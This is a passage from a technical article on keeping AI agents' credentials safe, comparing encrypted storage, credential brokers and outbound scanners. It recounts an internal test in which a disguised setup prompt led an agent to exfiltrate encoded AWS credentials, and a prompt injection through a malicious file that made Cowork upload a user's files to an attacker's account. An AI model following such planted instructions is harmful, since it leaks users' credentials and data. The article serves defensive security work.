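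Programs must also erase credentials deliberately. When a program has finished with memory, it usually just marks it as free, and the old contents stay until something overwrites them. ZeroClaw's store returns a decrypted credential as an ordinary string, which behaves this way. Its hardening notes recommend a special type for credentials that would shorten their time in memory and prevent accidental logging. *Crate secure_data*, a Rust library, provides such types, which overwrite their memory after use and keep the value out of debugging output. They can't overwrite copies that other code made, for example to build a request header, or parts of memory that the operating system moved to disk.

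Some programs decrypt credentials much earlier than in the upload example. AlexClaw's *Encryption at Rest* describes a startup step that decrypts the credentials and loads every setting into memory. The key to the database is in the .env file, so an agent that could read both that file and the database could decrypt every credential. OpenClaw's *Secrets Management* (2026) also resolves credentials when the program starts, not when a request needs them. One advantage is that a missing credential stops the program at once instead of interrupting a task hours later. Netclaw's documentation describes credentials as "decrypted only when needed", but also explains that the program adds them to its provider connections at startup, so an operator can't tell from that phrase alone how long they stay in plain text.

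### How much a shorter lifetime helps

Suppose the agent in the example runs for eight hours and makes 20 uploads of three seconds each. If the program decrypts the token at startup, the token is readable for all eight hours. If the program decrypts the token for each upload and erases it properly afterward, the token is readable for a total of 60 seconds. A single copy of the machine's memory, such as the file a program leaves behind when it crashes, would then have about a 1 in 480 chance of containing the token if the copy were made at a random time.

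A hostile program that keeps running can wait for the next upload. If w is the time it watches, t the length of an upload, T the length of the day and n the number of uploads at random times, the chance that it sees at least one is about:

P = 1 − (1 − (w + t)/T)^n

| Time the program watches | Chance that it sees the token |
|---|---|
| One instant | 0.2% |
| 10 minutes | 35% |
| 1 hour | 93% |

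A malicious upload command, or a compromised package that it loads, always gets the token, because the agent program passes the token to the command. Keeping the token decrypted for one second instead of three would make no difference, since copying it takes far less than a second. Only narrow permissions or a short validity period would limit the damage.

The calculation also assumes that the hostile program can't decrypt the stored token itself. If the program can read the file containing the master key, it doesn't have to wait for an upload, and the short plain-text lifetime achieves very little. An operator should therefore move the master key out of the program's reach before shortening that lifetime.

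### What encrypted storage stops

Encrypted storage protects well against accidental exposure of the configuration file. If an agent reads the file to debug a failed connection, the credential enters the context window as ciphertext, which neither the model provider nor an attacker can use without the master key. The same applies if a developer commits the file without the master key, or if someone obtains a backup that contains only the encrypted values. The ciphertext still reveals the credential's length, which KeyClaw lists as something it isn't designed to hide.

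An outbound scanner may flag this harmless text. The 136 hexadecimal digits in the example can't reach Revka's entropy threshold, but they would trigger zeptoclaw's warning for runs of 64 or more. An exception for the "enc2:" prefix should require the full format, because otherwise a real key with that prefix added could get past the scanner.

Encrypting a credential protects only the encrypted copy. GitGuardian found each working credential in about eight places on a machine, so the other seven or so may still be in plain text. In the NordLayer case, if the project's configuration file had been encrypted, the assistant's first leaks would have contained only ciphertext. But when the assistant later retrieved all the machine's environment variables, it would still have found any credentials that another program had decrypted and placed there.

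ZeroClaw's hardening notes come from a review of enject, a command-line tool that supplies credentials to programs. One of enject's principles is to have no command that exports a stored credential, because an agent could run it. ZeptoClaw has a command that decrypts its configuration for editing, so an operator who uses it shouldn't leave the master key in the agent's environment.

After the review, ZeroClaw's developers extended the default block on reading sensitive files to cover writing and editing them. The file tools check a path both as the agent wrote it and after following any links to the real location. They also refuse any file with more than one name (hard link), because a harmless name inside the workspace could otherwise lead to a key outside it. The blocked names include .env and .git-credentials, and the blocked folders include .ssh and .aws. The notes don't list ZeroClaw's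 own .secret_key file, although their entry for "key filenames" may cover it. A separate default confines the file tools to the workspace. An operator can test both rules by asking the agent to read a dummy file named .secret_key.

The notes list three remaining risks. The first is that someone induces the model to print credentials from tool output. Encryption can't prevent this, because a program has already decrypted the credential by the time a tool prints it. Printed output was also the most common route for leaks in Chen and colleagues' study of skills. Netclaw masks known credential formats in tool output before the model receives it, but plain passwords can still get through. Netclaw's documentation claims that the agent can never read or exfiltrate the raw values, but it also explains that a credential can appear in tool output.

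Another admitted risk is that programs with equal privileges can read the environment of a program that the agent program started. The operator can reduce this risk by starting each command with an almost empty environment and adding only the credential that the command needs. OpenClaw's configuration allows this for the helper command that fetches credentials from a vault. In its example, the helper receives only two named variables. A clean environment prevents one command from inheriting another's credentials, but the commands can still read each other's environments if they run under the same account. Separate accounts or containers prevent that.

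The last risk in the notes is that some tools other than the file reader may still accept sensitive material without the same checks. ZeroClaw's developers propose one shared policy for every tool that handles credentials. Until all the tools follow it, the permissions of the account they run under are the more dependable limit, because the operating system enforces them on every program the agent starts.

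## Decrypting outside the agent and scanning what remains

Encrypted storage stops protecting a credential once a program decrypts it for one of the agent's commands. A credential broker avoids this by decrypting the credential outside the agent. The agent holds only a placeholder that no service accepts, and the broker replaces it with the real credential in requests that it approves. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* justifies this design on the grounds that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't be exfiltrated from it.

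The same article describes an internal test from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a step to read the user's AWS credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the prompt, defences that look for instructions the user didn't give had nothing to detect. The encoding would also have hidden the key from a search for its exact text. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking access to the file, work in this situation. With a broker, an operator can remove such files and the agent can still use most of the services that the credentials give access to.

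### One request through a broker

Suppose an agent reports each morning on the open issues in a company's GitHub repository.

1. The operator stores a GitHub token in the broker's encrypted store. A rule allows the token only in the authorization header of GET requests, which normally read data, to api.github.com.
2. When the agent starts, its GITHUB_TOKEN variable contains a placeholder. The agent's script puts the placeholder in the header, as it would a real token.
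3. The request reaches the broker, which decrypts TLS in the same way as an inspecting egress proxy.
4. The broker checks the host, the method and the position of the placeholder. If any of them breaks the rule, the broker refuses the request and records the attempt, and the token stays encrypted.
5. If the request passes, the broker decrypts the token in its own memory and puts it in place of the placeholder.
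6. The broker opens a connection to GitHub, checks GitHub's certificate and forwards the request.
7. The broker searches the response for the token, puts the placeholder back wherever it finds one, and passes the response to the agent. It then erases the plain-text token.

In step 4, the broker has to compare the host name in the request to open a connection with the one inside the encrypted request. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that code in a sandbox may be able to reach a forbidden host if the proxy checks only the first name.

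The placeholder should reveal nothing about the credential. *sproxy (secure proxy)*, an open-source broker for coding agents, generates a random placeholder for each session that stops working when the session ends. In KeyClaw's documentation examples, the placeholder contains the first five characters of the credential. This barely weakens a long random key, but it reveals most of an eight-character password.

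A broker that replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request can leak the credential. If the agent wrote the placeholder in a public GitHub issue, the broker would insert the real token there. According to Anthropic's *Credentials*, a reference for its hosted agents, the operator can allow replacement in headers, the body or both. Allowing it only in headers is safer, but doesn't work for services that require the key in the body. The proxy described in Docker's *Credentials* overwrites the authentication header regardless of what the sandbox put there, so it doesn't have to search the request for a placeholder.

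### Cleaning the response

Some services return the credential they received. For example, a debugging page may list the request's headers, or an error message may include the rejected key. If the broker passed such a response on unchanged, the real credential would enter the context window.

The broker inserted the value itself, so it can search the response for that value and its common encodings. It has to decompress the response first. If the response arrives in pieces, the broker can catch a 40-character token that spans two pieces by holding back the last 39 characters of each piece. This delays the text much less than waiting for the whole response.

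Anthropic removes sensitive values from the error responses it records when testing a stored credential. OpenAI's guide to credentials for hosted agents and Deno's security documentation describe replacing placeholders with real credentials in requests, but don't mention removing those credentials from ordinary responses. An operator can check whether they are removed by sending a fake credential to a test server that returns whatever it receives.

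A search for the inserted value can't find a credential that the service has just created. Login services return new access tokens, and many providers show a new API key only once, in the response to the request that created it. The broker should store such a value and give the agent another placeholder. Docker masks login tokens this way, but has an option that sends the real token response into the sandbox.

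The service still receives the real credential and could store it or show it to someone else. E2B, which also inserts credentials outside its sandboxes, therefore tells operators to approve only hosts they trust.

### What current products protect

OpenAI keeps credentials in a vault that the operator attaches to a session. Each credential has a list of exact host names, and the proxy supplies the credential only to those hosts, over HTTPS on two permitted ports. A separate list controls which hosts the sandbox can contact, so the agent can download a package from a registry that never receives the GitHub token.

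OpenAI's protection covers API requests from sandboxes that OpenAI hosts. It doesn't supply credentials to an operator's own machines or to tools that run in the operator's application. Replacing a credential in the vault leaves the old one in any existing sandbox, and deleting a credential from the vault doesn't revoke it at the provider or stop the session. After a leak, the operator has to revoke the credential at the provider and stop the session.

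Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, works in a similar way, but after a key is replaced, a running session uses the new one from its next call, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The service never returns stored values, but Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that anyone with an API key for the same workspace can use the vault's credentials in a new session. A thief who stole such a key, as METR's attacker stole a provider key, could use every service the vault has credentials for without learning those credentials.

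The broker's security depends just as much on the network settings. If an operator marks a credential as unrestricted, Anthropic's proxy inserts it in requests to any host that the sandbox may contact. Pluto Security, which reviewed the service from outside, found that the default network setting allows full internet access. With both settings in place, the proxy would insert the real key in a request to an attacker's server, which would defeat the broker. Pluto Security also found six hosts on the permitted list that the operator hadn't added. Listing the permitted hosts for each credential avoids both problems.

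Deno similarly inserts a credential only into requests to hosts approved for that credential. But its sandboxes can contact any host by default, so source code, customer records and credentials that the broker doesn't hold can still leave. Anthropic's agent for Slack is stricter by default, because its proxy blocks any request that matches no rule.

Cloudflare (2026) passes a sandbox's requests through code that the developer writes to attach the credential. Each sandbox trusts its own certificate authority, whose private key stays outside the sandbox. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the code refuses and logs everything except GET requests. The developer can make the rules as narrow as the task needs, but an error in the code can send a credential to the wrong place.

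### Credentials that never travel in the request

A broker can't replace a placeholder that doesn't appear in the request. This happens when a program uses the credential to calculate something and sends only the result. AWS requests work this way:

signature = HMAC(k, m)

Here m is a summary of the request, k is a key calculated from the secret access key, and HMAC is a keyed hash function. If the agent's program calculates k from a placeholder, the signature is wrong and AWS rejects the request. Zuplo lists this as a limit of Anthropic's vaults. A broker can replace the signature with one calculated from the real key, but it needs code for each signing scheme. OpenAI recommends keeping such a credential in the operator's application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation.

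Database drivers have a similar problem. PostgreSQL commonly uses SCRAM, a login method in which the server sends a random challenge and the driver answers with a proof calculated from the password. Because the password itself is never sent, sproxy runs a local database endpoint. The agent logs in to it with a temporary token, and sproxy connects to the actual database with the real password.

SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, relies on a private key that signs data from the login exchange. A separate program can hold the key outside the sandbox and return only signatures. The agent then can't copy the key, but while it can reach that program, it can log in to any server that accepts the key. OpenSSH can restrict a key to named servers. For Git, HTTPS is often simpler and works with an ordinary broker.

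If a program rejects the broker's certificate, sproxy can pass its traffic through without decrypting it. But sproxy then can't insert the real credential, so the credential has to be inside the agent's environment.

A purpose-built tool avoids many of these problems. Anthropic gives the example of an MCP server that accepts Git commands from the agent and forwards them to a proxy on the host, which adds the credentials. This approach doesn't require intercepting TLS, but someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service.

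### Misusing an authorised connection

An agent can do harm with a credential that it never sees. If text in an issue leads the reporting agent to try to delete a repository, and the token and the broker's rule both allow it, the broker will authenticate the request. Niu and colleagues list a related weakness in current designs, where outbound calls share the same credentials regardless of which source prompted them. They treat this as a failure to control what crosses the boundary between the agent and other systems.

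An attacker can also supply their own API key. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine and keeps the user's credentials outside it. Its proxy had to allow requests to Anthropic's own API. An outside researcher demonstrated an attack using a malicious file in the user's folder, which contained instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy approved the upload because it checked only the host name.

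Anthropic now passes requests to its API only if they carry the session's own token. The company suggests treating approval of a domain as permission to use every function there. It also reports that the established isolation software in its products held, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. This is a reason to build a broker on an existing proxy such as Envoy, which Anthropic says can insert credentials.

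Rules about methods and paths limit misuse, but an agent can still take a permitted action that the user didn't want. Even a rule that allows only GET requests lets the agent put data in the URL.

### Short-lived and narrowly scoped tokens

The operator can limit the harm from misuse by giving the broker a credential with fewer permissions. The reporting agent needs a token that can read the issues of one repository. If the broker holds only that token, an agent under an attacker's control could copy those issues but couldn't delete the repository or read another one. The service enforces this limit, so it holds even if the broker's own rule is wrong.

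A short token lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works. If someone steals a token at a random point in its lifetime L and first uses it after a delay d, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/L, or 0 if d is longer than L.

| Token lifetime | Used after 5 minutes | Used after 45 minutes | Used the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 0% |
| No expiry | 100% | 100% | 100% |

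Expiry works best against copies of a token that someone finds later in a log, backup or old commit. It does much less against an attacker who induces an agent to send a token and is waiting to receive it, while narrow permissions protect in both cases.

Services that issue short-lived access tokens often also provide a refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token. The refresh token should stay in the broker, because a thief could use it to keep renewing access. Anthropic's vaults can renew access tokens for the agent. In Cowork, the virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can revoke it without cancelling the user's own login.

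### What the scanner does now

A scanner used with a broker should check requests before the broker inserts the credential. If it ran afterwards, it would find a real credential in every authenticated request and need an exception for each service.

A brokered credential should never appear in a request before the broker inserts it. If one does, either the broker has leaked it or another copy exists on the machine. The scanner can block the request without checking the destination, since even GitHub should not receive a real GitHub token directly from the agent. Only the few credentials still inside the agent's process need destination bindings. The list for known-value matching is therefore short, and for most entries the scanner can simply block any request that contains them.

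Placeholders can serve as canary credentials. The agent has no reason to send one to an unapproved host, so an attempt to do so is strong evidence of an attack or a serious mistake. A sample entry in sproxy's log records a blocked request to "attacker.com" under the rule for a GitHub token. As with other canaries, calls to the model provider need an exception.

Pattern rules now serve mainly to detect keys that the operator never issued, such as those pasted into a chat by a user or supplied by an attacker. In the Cowork case, a scanner could have detected an unfamiliar key in a request to a familiar host. Keys that users paste also have to be removed before they reach the model provider, and a broker for other services doesn't remove them. KeyClaw covers traffic to the model provider and by default blocks requests it can't inspect, including any larger than 2 MB. A long session with several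 screenshots could exceed that limit.

Entropy becomes a secondary signal because the broker leaves fewer real leaks to find, so a larger share of entropy alerts are false. The scanner should recognise placeholders before it calculates entropy, since a random placeholder looks just like a key.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an agent uses ten credentials, of which a broker holds seven and the agent's process holds three. An attacker tries to make the agent send one of the ten, each equally likely, and would always succeed without defences. The scanner catches 55% of real credentials, the rate of the output sanitizer in Chauhan and Revankar's test. The other numbers are illustrative.

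| Defences | Calculation | Leak probability per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Scanner only | 1 × 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Broker only | 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 |
| Broker and scanner | 0.3 × 0.45 | 0.135 |

An attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has a 13.5% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in five attempts is 1 − 0.865⁵, or 52%.

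Stopping the agent at the first alert helps, especially if placeholders raise alerts too. If the scanner ignores placeholders, each attempt has a 0.135 chance of a leak and a 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 chance of an alert. The chance that a leak comes before the first alert is then 0.135/(0.135 + 0.165), or 45%. If the scanner also catches 55% of misdirected placeholders, the chance of an alert rises to 0.55 per attempt, and the chance that a leak comes first falls to 0.135/(0.135 + 0.55), or about 20%.

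### Why the layers are not independent

Multiplying 0.3 by 0.45 assumes that the attacker chooses at random and that the scanner works equally well on every credential. Both assumptions are probably too favourable. An attacker who learns which values are placeholders will ask for the other three. If 80% of attempts target those three, the leak probability is 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.36.

The credentials that remain in the process may also be the hardest to detect. Database passwords and request-signing keys often stay there because they don't suit a broker, and many have no recognisable prefix. If the scanner catches only 30% of them, the leak probability is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 even with random targeting, and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 without it.

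Repeated attempts are not independent either. If the scanner can't decode one altered value, it will probably miss the same alteration every time.

The broker and the scanner also often run in the same proxy. If the agent bypasses that proxy, the scanner can't inspect its traffic, but the seven brokered credentials are still safe because the agent has only placeholders for them. The leak probability in the example would rise to 0.3. An attacker who takes control of the proxy can read all seven and switch off the scanner. Running the scanner separately would therefore preserve some protection for the other three.

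The table below compares the three defences for each cause of a leak, assuming the agent can't read the master key or bypass the broker.

| Cause of the leak | Encrypted storage | Broker | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a configuration file | Exposes only ciphertext | Exposes only a placeholder | Catches plain values it recognises |
| A developer commits or copies the file | Protects if the master key isn't included | Exposes only a placeholder | Can catch plain values if it checks commits |
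| A command prints the environment | No protection after decryption | Protects brokered credentials | Can mask known values before the model receives them |
| A user pastes a key into a chat | No protection | No protection | Catches known formats, misses many passwords |
| A malicious skill or plug-in sends credentials | No protection after decryption | Protects brokered credentials | Catches recognisable values in readable traffic |
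| An attacker asks for an altered value | No protection after decryption | Protects brokered credentials | Often misses it |
| A service returns the credential | No protection | Removes the value it inserted, if it cleans responses | Can catch newly issued keys in known formats |
| The agent misuses an authorised connection | No protection | Limits hosts, methods and paths | Catches it only if the request contains a suspicious key |
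| The agent signs requests itself | Protects the stored copy only | Needs a special tool or endpoint | Catches the key if the agent sends it in readable form |
| An attacker takes over the broker | Protects only credentials the broker can't decrypt | No protection | Helps only if it runs separately |
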